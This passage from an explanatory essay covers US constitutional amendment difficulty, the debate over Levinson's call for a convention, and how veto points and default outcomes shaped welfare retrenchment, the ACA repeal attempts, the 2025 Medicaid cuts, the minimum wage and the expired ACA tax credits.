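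### Does Article V explain why amendments are rare?

Levinson assumes that amendments are rare because Article V makes them hard. Political scientists have tested this by comparing constitutions, with conflicting results.

The best-known measure of how hard constitutions are to amend comes from Donald Lutz's *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), which covers the fifty American states and 32 countries. His index adds up points for each step that an amendment must pass, with more points for larger majorities. He based the points on how amendment rates differed among American states. The US Constitution scored 5.1, second only to Yugoslavia's, and averaged about one amendment every eight years. Across his sample, constitutions with harder procedures tended to have fewer amendments, and longer constitutions tended to have more.

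Tom Ginsburg and James Melton disagreed in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015). Using a much larger collection of national constitutions, they found that the published indices of amendment difficulty often contradicted each other and did little to predict how often a country amended its constitution. The rate at which the country had amended its previous constitution was a better predictor. They took this earlier rate as a sign of *amendment culture*, meaning shared attitudes about whether changing a constitution is normal.

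Comparing Australia and Switzerland makes it plausible that how often a country amends its constitution depends on more than the majority required. In both countries an amendment needs a majority of voters nationally and majorities in more than half the states or cantons. The Swiss have amended their constitution well over a hundred times since 1874, while Australians have approved 8 of 45 proposals since 1901. But the rules differ in one important way. In Switzerland 100,000 citizens can force a vote on an amendment, while in Australia only Parliament can put one to the voters. A country's past amendment rate may also reflect the rules it had at the time. For example, Americans never amended the Articles of Confederation, which required unanimity.

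In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2022), Tsebelis defended the importance of amendment rules. He measured rigidity by the veto players whose consent an amendment needs and the majorities they must reach. Rigid constitutions should all have few significant amendments, while flexible ones should vary widely, because flexible rules allow change that people may or may not want. In the nine-member chamber, for example, a simple majority would change a law at 3 but not one at 5. Tsebelis found the predicted pattern among democracies. A study that compares only averages can miss it, especially if it counts a technical correction the same as the creation of a new upper house.

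The American states have held more than 230 constitutional conventions, according to Levinson, and every state constitution is easier to amend than the national one. This suggests that Americans have no general aversion to constitutional change, although state constitutions also need more updating because they tend to be longer and more detailed. The same Article V produced four amendments in eight years after none in the previous forty, so the difficulty of its procedure can't fully explain how often the Constitution is amended. The procedure probably keeps the number of amendments low, and public reverence for the Constitution and party divisions reduce it further. That reverence may come partly from the procedure, since Madison hoped that people would venerate a constitution they seldom reopened.

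### What ordinary laws can do

Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor and Levinson's friend and frequent co-author, opposes a convention. In their *Democracy and Dysfunction*, an exchange of letters that began in 2015, he questions whether the system is broken and suggests that Levinson's real complaint is that opponents can block policies he likes. At the time, a Democratic president and 46 senators were using the same veto points to protect the health insurance law and much of the welfare state from a Republican Congress. Balkin adds that the United States recovered from the 2008 recession better than most Western democracies, including parliamentary ones with fewer vetoes. The comparison shows that a country with many vetoes can do well, but it doesn't show that the vetoes helped.

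Balkin also argues, in Pozen's summary, that measures short of amendment could cure the most serious defects. Congress could let states elect several members of the House from one district. States could also agree to give their electors to the presidential candidate who wins the most votes nationally. This agreement would take effect once states with a majority of the electors had joined, and fifteen jurisdictions had joined by May 2019.

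Levinson agrees that replacing single-member districts would take only a statute. An 1842 law made states elect House members from such districts, for the good reason that some states had been giving every seat to the party that won statewide. He would now divide a state like Texas into six-seat districts, where a candidate with just over a seventh of the vote would be sure of winning a seat. But he thinks it inconceivable that House members would vote to abolish the districts that elected them. In his half of Levinson and Balkin's *Two Letters on Democracy and Dysfunction* (2020), he objects that the agreement among states would still let a candidate win with well under half the vote. It would also certainly face a lawsuit, and Congress might have to approve it.

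Although Levinson and Balkin agree about much of the law, they disagree about what politicians will do. Levinson is probably right that legislators seldom vote against their own interests, but they sometimes do so under pressure. The Senate resisted direct election of senators for years and gave way in 1911, when the states had come close to forcing a convention on it. A serious threat of a convention may therefore achieve some of what Levinson wants, even if none is held.

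Pozen lists other changes that need no amendment, including statehood for Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. Admitting both would bring the Senate a little closer to equal representation without changing the two-senator rule. He warns that informal change can also produce results Levinson would hate, and cites President Trump's 2018 plan to deny citizenship by executive order to children born in the United States to parents who were there unlawfully.

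The same flexibility leads Cass Sunstein to doubt that Article V does much to prevent change. In The New Republic's *It Could Be Worse*, a review of the 2006 book, he notes that the New Deal transformed the national government without altering a word of the Constitution. If amendment were easier, he expects the country would spend its time on flag-burning and same-sex marriage. His argument is fair for rights and federal powers, where the text is vague, but it doesn't address the Senate, whose composition he considers the strongest of Levinson's complaints. Relying on reinterpretation also gives judges more power, because a reading that most people dislike is as hard to overturn by amendment as the text itself.

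### Sherry's objections

In *Democracy Uncaged*, a 2008 review of Levinson's book, the law professor Suzanna Sherry accuses him of exaggerating the Constitution's defects and playing down the danger of a convention. She concedes that giving states equal votes in the Senate is unfair, but says this rarely matters outside the Senate's special powers and the blocking of legislation. Her concession seems larger than she makes it sound, since most complaints about the Senate concern blocked legislation.

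Sherry is more persuasive on the Electoral College. When she wrote, it had made the loser of the popular vote president only once in 120 years, although it did so again in 2016. Levinson complains that it favours small states, since every state gets two electors for its senators on top of those for its House seats. Sherry replies by calculating how likely one person's vote is to decide the election. In a state with *n* voters, the chance that one vote decides the state's result is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*, and the chance that the state decides the election is roughly proportional to *n*. Multiplying them gives √*n*, so voters in large states have more power. California has 66.8 times as many people as Wyoming, which would make a Californian's vote about eight times as powerful.

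That figure is too high, because California has only 18 times as many electors as Wyoming, which reduces the ratio to about two. The calculation also treats each vote as a coin toss, but in a state that one party always wins easily, a single vote has almost no chance of deciding anything, however large the state.

Levinson criticises veto points by asking readers whether blocking their opponents' programmes is worth the difficulty of passing their own. Sherry also notes that this question assumes readers have programmes to pass. Someone who wants the government to do as little as possible does not face that difficulty. Sherry offers this as a defence of vetoes, but it also supports the complaint that vetoes favour people who are content with existing law.

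Her main worry is what a convention would do to individual rights. In a 2007 poll, only 60% of Americans agreed that newspapers should be free to criticise the military's strategy and performance, and 58% thought that teachers should be allowed to lead prayers in public schools. Between 1998 and 2007, voters in 25 states wrote bans on same-sex marriage into their state constitutions. Most Americans now accept same-sex marriage, but if a convention had proposed a national ban in 2004 and 38 states had ratified it, 38 states would have to ratify its repeal.

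Levinson replied in the book that after a serious debate most of the public would support essential rights, though he admitted that the twentieth century gave grounds for fear. He later argued that a convention can only propose changes. Even the framers of 1787 needed ratification, and New York ratified by just 30 votes to 27. In 2025 he called the fear of a runaway convention "basically a red herring".

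This answer works only if Article V still governs ratification. Thirteen states could then reject an attack on free speech, but they could also reject a proportional Senate, so the convention would be about as safe and as powerless as Congress is now. Levinson himself doubts that anyone could bind a convention that speaks for the people, and notes that the 1787 convention replaced the ratification rule it was supposed to follow. If a new convention did the same and put its work to a national referendum, it could fix the defects on his list, but a simple majority of voters could then also remove the rights Sherry wants to protect.

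### How close a convention is

The campaigns for a convention come mainly from conservatives. The longest-running one seeks a federal balanced-budget amendment and claimed 28 state applications at the end of 2017. Convention of States, which wants limits on federal spending, federal power and terms of office, won its nineteenth state, South Carolina, in 2022. A campaign from the left for limits on election spending had collected five applications by 2016. Several states have withdrawn applications, mostly while under Democratic control. Many states have joined more than one campaign, so adding the totals together would count them more than once.

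Article V does not say whether the 34 applications must concern the same subject. If one state applies for a convention on the budget and another for a convention on the Electoral College, nobody knows whether Congress should count them together or separately. Levinson observes that it is also unclear who would decide. A Congress that preferred not to call a convention could use the uncertainty to delay.

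### One vote for each state?

Article V also does not specify how a convention would vote. Some conservative lawyers, including Robert Natelson, argue that it would follow the precedent of 1787, with one vote for each state and delegates probably chosen by the state legislatures. The 26 smallest states, with 17.5% of the population, could then control the convention, whereas in Congress they would also need the House to agree. The 25 states that Trump won three times would be one short of a majority.

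A convention with one vote per state would be unlikely to propose a proportional Senate. Voting by state at Philadelphia helped the small states win their equal Senate votes. Levinson expects that residents of the nine most populous states, who make up a majority of Americans, would regard such a convention as illegitimate. Votes in proportion to population would change what the convention proposed but not what could pass, because 13 states could still refuse to ratify and any over-represented state could still refuse to give up its equal vote.

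Others fear a convention that did reflect the national majority. In *Can this Constitution be Saved?*, Hochschild (2022), a political scientist who has spent most of her career studying American racial politics, can't think of a moment since 1787 when a majoritarian convention would have moved far towards racial equality. She also wonders whether equal votes for states might offer some protection if the national government turned against liberal democracy. Her example is California, which can act on climate change when Congress does not. But California can do this because of the powers that states keep, and it still could if small states such as Wyoming had fewer senators.

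The most practical objection comes from Levinson's wife and co-author, Cynthia Levinson, who shares his view of the Constitution's faults. She expects Americans to fight bitterly over the choice of delegates and the voting rules well before a convention met. He admits he has "no truly good answer". If Congress tried to settle these questions by law, the bill would have to pass the Senate, where each state has two votes.

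## Why enacted social programmes survive attempts to repeal them

Congress can repeal a statute by passing another one, so statutes lack the protection that Article V gives the Constitution. But a repeal must still get through both chambers and past the president, like any other bill. Once a law passes, it becomes the status quo, and the vetoes that used to obstruct reformers obstruct their opponents instead. This is only part of the reason that pensions, health insurance and other social programmes have often survived hostile governments.

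### Why Reagan and Thatcher cut so little

Margaret Thatcher became Britain's prime minister in 1979 and Ronald Reagan became US president in 1981, and both wanted a much smaller welfare state. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) that both largely failed to shrink it. *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (1996), in which he extended the comparison to Germany and Sweden, puts British spending on education, health, housing and cash benefits at 26.1% of trend national income in 1979 and 25.6% in 1990. The American share, which excludes Medicare, rose from 17.3% in 1979 to 17.9% in 1989.

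Spending totals can mislead, because rising unemployment pushes them up even when each claimant gets less, and some cuts take decades to affect spending. Pierson therefore also looked at the rules of each programme. Governments had tightened eligibility and trimmed benefits, but most of the main programmes still served their original purpose.

One explanation for why enacted social programmes survive is that changing them usually takes the agreement of several bodies. Democrats controlled the House throughout Reagan's presidency, and no member of Congress sponsored his plan to hand food stamps and the main cash benefit for poor families to the states.

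Social programmes also survive because voters punish cuts. A cut imposes a noticeable loss on beneficiaries but saves each taxpayer very little. Psychologists have found that people will take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Beneficiaries also often have an organisation to speak for them. By the late 1980s the American Association of Retired Persons had 28 million members and a staff of 1,300. Public pensions, which had been introduced without the help of such a lobby, helped to create it.

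Britain helps to separate the effect of vetoes from other causes because its government faced few veto points. Thatcher had a secure majority in the House of Commons and a divided opposition, so if vetoes were the main protection, she should have cut far more than Reagan. Instead she repeatedly backed away from restructuring the National Health Service. When she proposed to abolish the state's earnings-related pension, even the main employers' organisation objected, and she settled for reducing it. Pierson explains that a government with concentrated power also takes more of the blame, since voters know it could have spared them the cuts. Still, he credits Thatcher with several successes that Reagan could not match, so vetoes probably helped to protect programmes in the United States.

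Cuts succeeded where the losers received something in return or hardly noticed. Thatcher sold about 1.5 million publicly owned homes to their tenants, many of whom were glad to buy. Britain's earnings-related pension was vulnerable because it dated only from 1975. In an older scheme, today's workers pay for today's pensioners, so a switch to private saving would make one generation pay for both current pensioners and its own retirement. Reagan's cuts to unemployment insurance and cash benefits for poor families were easier because state governments ran these programmes jointly with the federal government and shared the blame.

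Pierson compared each country with its own past, which can't show what other governments would have done in the same years. *Was Pierson right?* (2018) addresses this with a synthetic control, a statistical estimate of how British and American welfare spending and similar measures would have developed without Thatcher and Reagan. It finds no significant difference between the estimates and what happened, which supports Pierson. Although the welfare state remained stable, inequality rose sharply in both countries in the 1980s, and Pierson thinks government policy played an important part.

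A harder case for Pierson's theory came a few months after the 1996 article, when Congress abolished Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the cash benefit for poor families, and gave the states fixed grants instead. President Clinton had vetoed two earlier versions but signed the third less than three months before he faced re-election. Pierson had found that programmes for the poor were no easier to cut than programmes for everyone, but this one was much easier. His account of voters still fits, because the programme was unpopular and its recipients had little power to punish politicians for cutting it. All the veto points still existed, but nobody who held one was willing to use it to stop the third bill.

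### The 2017 attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 paid states to extend Medicaid to more people on low incomes and subsidised private insurance for people who earned somewhat more. It also stopped insurers from refusing customers who were already ill, and fined most people who went without insurance. Republicans promised to repeal it and held more than fifty symbolic votes against it, according to Ragusa and Birkhead's *Congress in Reverse*. In 2017 they took control of the presidency and both chambers of Congress, so they could finally repeal it.

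Republicans had 52 senators, too few to end a filibuster, so they used *reconciliation*, a procedure that lets budget bills pass with a simple majority. A Senate rule named after Senator Robert Byrd bars provisions from these bills if they have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. Republicans could cut Medicaid and the subsidies with 51 votes, or 50 and the vice president's, but they would probably have needed 60 to let insurers refuse to cover sick people again.

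The table shows the main votes. Its last column gives the Congressional Budget Office's estimates of how many more people would have been uninsured in 2026 than under existing law.

| Bill | Vote in 2017 | Result | Additional uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Health Care Act | House, 4 May | Passed, 217–213 | 23 million |
| Better Care Reconciliation Act | Senate, 25 July | Failed, 43–57 | 22 million |
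| Repeal without a replacement | Senate, 26 July | Failed, 45–55 | 32 million |
| "Skinny" repeal | Senate, 28 July | Failed, 49–51 | 16 million |

The House bill would have replaced the subsidies, phased out the extra money for the Medicaid expansion and capped federal Medicaid payments per person. The Senate's Better Care bill was broadly similar, but it needed 60 votes because it included late additions that the budget office had not assessed. The "skinny" bill would have kept the Medicaid expansion and mainly removed the fines on people without insurance and on large employers that did not offer it.

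Every Democrat voted against the skinny bill, but they needed Republican votes to stop it, and Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and John McCain joined them. Collins and Murkowski had worried publicly about people in their states losing coverage, and the Republican governors of Ohio and Nevada, which had expanded Medicaid, had also fought the cuts. Their opposition is close to what Pierson describes. McCain fits that account less well, because he had just won a six-year term and had been diagnosed with brain cancer, so he had little to fear from voters. He objected to passing such a law without hearings or support from both parties.

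The need for two chambers to agree also affected how members voted. House Republicans passed their bill expecting the Senate to rewrite it. Senator Lindsey Graham called the skinny bill a disaster as policy, and voted for it only after assurances that the House would negotiate rather than pass it. A country with only the House might therefore not have repealed the law, since some of the 217 members who voted for the House bill might have been more careful if no other chamber could correct it.

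Congress later removed parts of the Affordable Care Act. The Republicans' tax law of December 2017 reduced the fine for being uninsured to zero from 2019. Two years later, with support from both parties, Congress repealed the act's taxes on expensive employer insurance, medical devices and insurers. These provisions all imposed costs, while the Medicaid expansion and the protection for people with existing illnesses survived. Repealing the taxes faced the same vetoes as repealing the benefits, so the difference probably came from whom the repeal would hurt.

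### Why the Medicaid cuts passed in 2025

In July 2025 Republicans used reconciliation again to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which made large cuts to both taxes and Medicaid. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the act would reduce federal Medicaid spending by roughly $900 billion over ten years and leave 10 million more people uninsured in 2034, about 7.5 million of them because of the Medicaid changes.

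Three Republican senators voted against the bill, the same number as in 2017. But the party now had 53 seats instead of 52, so the vote was tied and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie. The House then passed the Senate's version by 218 votes to 214. With one seat fewer and the same three dissenters, the bill would have failed, so the two results don't show that Medicaid had suddenly lost its protection.

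The default outcome had also changed. In 2017, taxes and insurance would stay as they were if the repeal bills failed. In 2025, many of the 2017 income tax cuts were due to expire at the end of the year, and party leaders put their extension in the same bill as the Medicaid cuts. A Republican who disliked the Medicaid cuts could no longer preserve the status quo by voting no, because most households' taxes would rise unless Congress passed something else in time. Congress could have extended the tax cuts separately, but that would have removed much of the pressure on reluctant members.

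The bill was also easier to defend than a repeal. It left the Medicaid expansion in place but required many of the adults it covers to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering, unless they are exempt. The budget office attributed about 5.3 million of the additional uninsured people to this requirement. Supporters argue that Medicaid should concentrate on people who cannot work, and that anyone who can meet the condition keeps their insurance. But when Arkansas tried a similar rule in 2018, about 18,000 people lost coverage within months, and researchers found no rise in employment.

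The methods used to cut Medicaid fit Pierson's finding that governments cut programmes most successfully when they hid the effects, divided the people who would lose, or compensated some of them. The work requirement must begin by January 2027, so most of its effects fall after the 2026 elections, and state officials rather than members of Congress will tell people they have lost coverage. Limits on the taxes that states use to help fund Medicaid phase in from 2028. A $50 billion fund for rural health care reduced opposition from senators who feared for their hospitals, and Murkowski voted yes after winning special terms for Alaska.

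Anyone who wants to restore the money must now change the law again. A Congress opposed to the cuts could try to do so through reconciliation, but President Trump could veto the bill. The cuts are now part of the status quo, so the vetoes protect them as they once protected the expansion.

### How often Congress repeals major laws

Health insurance is an unusually prominent case. Birkhead and Ragusa (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, searched newspapers, reference works and other texts from the time for every major repeal between 1877 and 2012. They found 89, or about 1.3 for each two-year Congress. One was the repeal in the 1940s of the Chinese Exclusion Acts, the first of which dated from 1882, so a law's survival for sixty years does not show that it is good.

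The study analysed repeals with the methods medical researchers use to measure how long patients live after a diagnosis, treating a law's repeal like a patient's death. The results partly support the account of vetoes. Laws were more likely to be repealed when Congress's membership had moved left or right since enactment, and less likely when the House and Senate were far apart politically. Tax laws were among the most vulnerable, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war.

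But the majority party's unity and its previous time in the minority had the largest effects. According to *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, Ragusa's 2015 LegBranch article about the study, repeal is most likely when a united party takes power after a long time in the minority. In 1995 Republicans took both chambers after forty years without control of the House. For that Congress, a one-standard-deviation increase in the party's unity raised the estimated probability of repeal by 208%, roughly tripling it. For a majority that had held both chambers for the previous decade, more unity made no difference.

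Under the model, repeal would have looked more promising in 2017 than in 2025. The model measures a party's time in the minority by counting the chambers it failed to control over five Congresses, or ten years. Out of a possible 10, the Republican count was 9 before 1995, 6 before 2017 and 4 before 2025. Two cases cannot test a statistical model, and the 2025 law would not count as a repeal of Medicaid. This also limits what the study can show about social programmes, because a programme that keeps its name but loses a tenth of its recipients counts as having survived.

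Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell looked at smaller programmes in *After Enactment* (2010). They tracked every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003 and estimated how its chance of ending changed over time. They too found that programmes do not last forever, and that a programme was more likely to end when the party balance in Congress had shifted from what it was when the programme was created. Small programmes seldom have a lobby like the pensioners', which may be why a change in Congress affects them so much.

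### Choosing a worse policy because it is easier to repeal

If repeal is difficult, legislators will take that into account before they agree to a law. Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues (2018) show in *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* that this can lead legislators to choose a policy they all know is worse than another. In the paper's model, circumstances change over time, every policy change needs the consent of several people, and each policy stays in force until they agree to replace it.

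A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. An enthusiast and a sceptic must agree on how to respond to a crisis, which a calm period will follow. They can do nothing, adopt a tax, or adopt a clumsy regulation. Doing nothing is worth 0 to each. The tax is worth 6 to the enthusiast and 3 to the sceptic in the crisis, and 1 to the enthusiast and −4 to the sceptic in the calm period. The regulation is worth 2 less than the tax to each in both periods. The sceptic writes the bills, and the enthusiast can only accept or reject them.

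The sceptic will not propose the tax, because the enthusiast would refuse to repeal it after the crisis and he would get 3 − 4 = −1 in total. The regulation gives him only 1 in the crisis, but the enthusiast will agree to repeal it in the calm, when it is worth 1 − 2 = −1 to her. He gets 1 in total and she gets 4. Both do better than if they had done nothing, although both prefer the tax to the regulation in every period.

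The result depends on how far apart the two are. In the table, only the value of the tax to the enthusiast in the calm period varies.

| Tax's value to the enthusiast in the calm | Sceptic's total from the tax | Sceptic's total from the regulation | What they adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 1 | The tax |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | The regulation |
| 3 | −1 | −3 | Nothing |

In the first row she will repeal the tax herself, so he has no reason to fear it. In the last row she values intervention so much that she will not give up even the regulation unless she gets the tax in its place, and he refuses both. Austen-Smith and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model, where legislators use inefficient policies when their disagreements are moderate. Legislators also use them when the economy is volatile, because it is not worth making a policy worse if it will be needed for a long time.

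The paper suggests that this may be why Republicans blocked market-based climate policy under President Obama, who then regulated power plants directly. It quotes the conservative writer Jim Manzi, who feared that a carbon tax would be a "one-way door". But Obama's agency issued those regulations without a vote in Congress, so his successor's agency could withdraw them without one. They were therefore easier to undo than a tax, whether or not they were inefficient. Carbon taxes can be reversed too. British Columbia, whose carbon tax the paper cites as a success that had won over its critics, abolished it for consumers in 2025. Ragusa and Birkhead also found that tax laws are especially prone to repeal, which weakens the case for fearing a permanent tax.

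That finding fits the paper's other examples better. In one, a government must raise taxes or cut spending to reduce its debt, and everyone agrees that cutting spending would do less harm to the economy. A supporter of social programmes may still insist on the tax rise, because she expects that conservatives will gladly reverse it later but would never agree to restore the spending. The paper cites evidence suggesting that spending cuts last longer than tax increases.

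### The decades before the reform

The vetoes that helped to save health coverage in 2017 had blocked its enactment for most of the twentieth century. President Truman asked Congress for national health insurance in 1945. Congress created Medicare for the elderly and Medicaid for some of the poor in 1965, but President Clinton's plan to cover everyone failed in 1994. Pierson notes that clear majorities of voters often favoured some form of national insurance, even when Democrats held both the presidency and Congress, but that determined minorities could still block it. The Affordable Care Act passed the Senate in December 2009 with exactly 60 votes, and Democrats lost the sixtieth seat a few weeks later.

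Delay also changed what reformers could pass. While Congress did nothing, employers came to insure most working families, and by 2009 a new system could disrupt the coverage those families already had. Obama promised them that they could keep the plans they liked. He also had to satisfy the last few senators whose votes he needed, one of whom insisted on dropping a government-run insurance plan from the bill.

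Britain's experience suggests that a social programme can survive without much help from vetoes, which gives supporters of public health coverage less reason to accept the drawbacks of vetoes. Parliament created the National Health Service with a single Act in 1946, over Conservative opposition. Voters protected it, and four decades later Thatcher's government was promising that it was safe in Conservative hands. Britons had been using the service for over sixty years by the time most of the Affordable Care Act took effect in the United States.

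One comparison isn't conclusive, because the parties and medical lobbies also differed. The NHS had more defenders than most programmes, and Thatcher used the same parliamentary power that had created it quickly to shrink public housing just as quickly. But for a programme with tens of millions of beneficiaries, the protection from vetoes hardly seems worth the delay, because voters might have protected it anyway. Vetoes could add more protection for a small programme whose users have little influence at elections, if someone with a veto cares enough to use it.

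## Laws that weaken or expire when nothing is done

The Affordable Care Act stayed in force when the Senate deadlocked over health insurance in 2017. After another deadlock in December 2025, millions of people lost part of their help with premiums because that help had an expiry date. The vetoes worked the same way both times, but the default outcome was different. A law that pays or guarantees money can fix the amount, tie it to an index such as consumer prices, or end it on a set date.

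| Law | If Congress does nothing | Who needs a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Federal minimum wage | It stays at $7.25 an hour while prices rise | People who want to maintain its value |
| Social Security benefits | They rise with prices | People who want to cut them |
| Enlarged health-insurance tax credits | They ended after 2025 | People who want them back |

### The federal minimum wage since 2009

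The federal minimum wage last rose in July 2009, to $7.25 an hour. Between then and October 2026, consumer prices rose by 57%, with the index going from 215.351 to 337.511, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2009, 2026). A minimum wage that kept pace would be $11.36. Instead, $7.25 buys what $4.63 bought in 2009, a 36% loss of purchasing power.

Other estimates differ because they use another index or another starting date. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a much higher minimum, puts the loss at 30% and the indexed wage at about $10.60 in *Setting high standards for a federal minimum wage*. The institute's series uses the "chained" price index, as Zipperer notes in *Real value of the minimum wage (adjusted for inflation)*. This index rises more slowly because it allows for shoppers switching to goods that have become relatively cheaper.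 Starting in July 2009 makes the loss look large, since the wage had just gone up three summers in a row. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calculates that the federal minimum has averaged $9.92 over its history in January 2026 prices. The present wage is 27% below that average and 43% below the 1968 peak.

Thirty states and the District of Columbia now have a minimum wage above the federal one. The Cato Institute found that the average minimum wage across the country, weighted by working-age population, rose from $7.45 in January 2010 to $12.13 in January 2026, a gain of 8% after inflation. Nineteen states and the District also index their minimum to prices, so deadlock there no longer lowers its real value.

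But the average includes many people whose minimum wage has not changed. Twenty states still use $7.25, and 37.5% of working-age Americans live under it. Cato's paper argues that lawmakers in those places have chosen a low minimum because local wages are low. It also argues that a federal minimum of $17 would reach 75 to 80% of the median wage in the hardest-hit areas by 2031 and reduce employment there. The Economic Policy Institute responds that studies of minimum wages this high relative to the local median have found little or no job loss.

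An unchanged minimum wage law is weak evidence that a state's legislators chose to keep it, because they may never have voted on the question. Alabama's legislature did make a choice in 2016, when it overrode a higher minimum that the city of Birmingham had adopted. Voters have usually approved increases when asked directly. Civic Media's *The Minimum Wage* (2026), from a programme that supports an increase, counts 28 approvals in 32 state ballot measures between 1996 and 2024. But campaigners tend to hold such votes where they expect to win, and most of the twenty states don't let citizens put a law on the ballot.

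Both think tanks agree that hardly anyone still earns as little as $7.25, because market wages have risen past it. The federal minimum has therefore lost most of its effect without a vote to repeal it. This suits people who would prefer no minimum wage at all, which is the position taken in Cato's paper.

### Policy drift

The minimum wage is a standard example of *policy drift*, a concept that the political scientist Jacob Hacker developed in a 2004 article, *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*. Hacker was responding to Pierson and others, who had found that American social programmes came through the 1980s largely intact. He accepted that the rules had changed little, but employers were dropping health insurance and replacing guaranteed pensions with savings accounts. People therefore faced larger risks, and the same public programmes covered a smaller share of those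 risks. Researchers who look only for cuts in the rules will miss this loss of protection.

Hacker expects drift where a law is hard to replace and leaves officials little discretion. Officials cannot reinterpret a dollar figure in a statute, for example. If they have more discretion, they may use an old law for new purposes themselves, which he calls *conversion*.

In *Winner-Take-All Politics* (2010), Hacker and Pierson reserve the term "drift" for cases where politicians could have updated an outdated policy but did not, because interests that gained from the delay used veto points to obstruct the change. The minimum wage only partly fits this definition. The House voted for a $15 minimum in 2019, and the Senate never took up the bill. But in 2021 only 42 senators supported $15, so that proposal would have failed even without the filibuster. A smaller increase may have had majority support,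 but none has passed.

Drift can also favour people who want a larger government. Until the 1980s, American income tax thresholds were fixed sums, so inflation pushed people into higher brackets even when their real incomes had not risen. Congress collected more revenue without voting for a tax increase. Reagan's 1981 tax law indexed the thresholds to inflation from 1985, and since then Congress has had to vote for a tax increase to get the extra revenue.

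### Benefits that rise with prices

The government regularly adjusts Social Security, the federal pension programme, to the consumer price index, according to the Congressional Research Service. The adjustments have been automatic since 1975. The index used, which covers wage earners and clerical workers, rose by 57% between July 2009 and October 2026. A $1,000 monthly benefit that kept pace with it would have grown to about $1,570, while the minimum wage did not change. The pension increases required no new votes in the deadlocked Congress.

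Indexation also limits generosity. Before 1975 Congress had to vote for each increase, and it tended to do so shortly before elections. Many Republicans supported automatic adjustment partly because they expected it to cost less than this bidding for votes.

Even Social Security does not protect pensioners completely when Congress does nothing. Pensioners whose income exceeds a threshold pay income tax on their benefits. Congress set the threshold at $25,000 for a single person in 1983 and did not index it, so inflation brings more pensioners above it each year. The programme also draws on a reserve that its trustees expect to run out in the early 2030s. If Congress has not acted by then, the programme will be able to pay only what its taxes bring in, which would mean an automatic cut of roughly a fifth or more.

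A minimum wage indexed to prices still falls further behind other people's pay over time, because wages usually rise faster than prices. The Economic Policy Institute wants to set the federal minimum at two-thirds of the median wage, or about $17.70 now, and keep it at that ratio. A legislator who agreed to this would be protecting workers from inflation and also deciding how they should share in future growth.

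Opponents of a higher minimum wage sometimes fight harder against indexing it to inflation than against the increase. Missouri voters approved a $15 minimum wage in 2024, with annual adjustments for inflation to follow. In 2025, the state legislature kept the $15 minimum but repealed the adjustments.

### The health-insurance tax credits

The Affordable Care Act subsidizes private insurance through tax credits, which at first went only to people with incomes up to four times the federal poverty level. In 2021 a pandemic relief law enlarged the credits and opened them to people above that limit, so that nobody who qualified had to pay more than 8.5% of their income for a standard plan. Both changes were to last two years, and in 2022 Congress extended them only to the end of 2025.

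When government funding ran out on 1 October 2025, Senate Democrats refused to vote for a new spending bill unless it also extended the credits. Much of the federal government shut down for 43 days, the longest shutdown until then. Democrats could keep the government closed but could not make the majority renew the credits, and the closure hurt people they wanted to help. On 10 November eight members of their caucus voted for a bill to reopen the government, in return for a promise of a separate vote on the credits.

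The Senate held that vote on 11 December. A three-year extension won 51 votes to 48, nine short of the 60 it needed. A Republican alternative, which would have put money into health savings accounts, failed by the same margin. Four Republicans voted for both. The credits shrank to their old size on 1 January 2026. A week later the House passed a three-year extension by 230 votes to 196, as Thomas (2026) reports in *ACA Sign-Ups Dip by 1M After Pandemic Subsidy Expires*. A few Republicans had joined the Democrats to force the vote against their leaders' wishes. The bill then stalled in the Senate, according to Luhby (2026) in *Obamacare enrollment drops after enhanced premium subsidies expire*.

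Majorities in both chambers had voted for an extension, but the credits still ended. Even without the filibuster, President Trump could have vetoed the bill. But if the 2021 law had made the larger credits permanent, their opponents would have needed to pass a repeal, and the same votes suggest they would have failed.

Average monthly premium payments rose 58%, from $113 to $178, according to Mint's *Affordable Care Act enrollment could drop by nearly 6 million in 2026*. The increase would have been larger, but many people switched to cheaper plans that cover less. The average deductible, the amount a patient pays before most coverage begins, rose from $2,759 to $3,786. The number of people with paid-up coverage fell from 22.1 million in 2025 to 19.2 million in February 2026, according to *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group.

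The Trump administration attributes the fall to its campaign against fraudulent enrolment. That campaign may explain part of it, but the administration announced its largest purge, of 760,000 people, only in September 2026, so the February figure cannot include them. Fraud also doesn't explain well why sign-ups fell by 44% among people with incomes between four and five times the poverty level, who had lost their whole credit. Somebody who enrols strangers without their knowledge would more likely choose people poor enough to get free plans, because those people receive no bill.

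Some states again filled part of the gap. Enrolment fell by 6% in the states that run their own marketplaces and by 15% in the federal marketplace, according to KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026). It rose only in New Mexico, the only state that fully replaces the lost federal money, as HealthDay's *Shopping For A 2027 Health Plan?* (2026) reports. In Washington state, some people get at most $35 a month in help.

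Opponents had serious reasons to let the larger credits expire. Congress had enlarged the credits during a pandemic that had since ended, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that extending them permanently would cost about $350 billion over ten years. The larger credits also ended on the date Congress had set, although many people had made plans based on five years of lower premiums.

Democrats have promised to restore the larger ACA credits, but the Congress elected in November does not meet until 3 January 2027, after the 15 December deadline to choose a plan that starts on 1 January (Henderson, *ACA Subsidies Deadline*, 2026). The market has meanwhile adapted to smaller credits. Cigna will leave all eleven states where it sells these plans, and other insurers are leaving some states, according to The Pulse of NH's *With premiums on the rise, what to know* (2026). Restoring the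 credits would now require winning back customers and insurers that a renewal in 2025 would have kept.

### Voting over tomorrow's default

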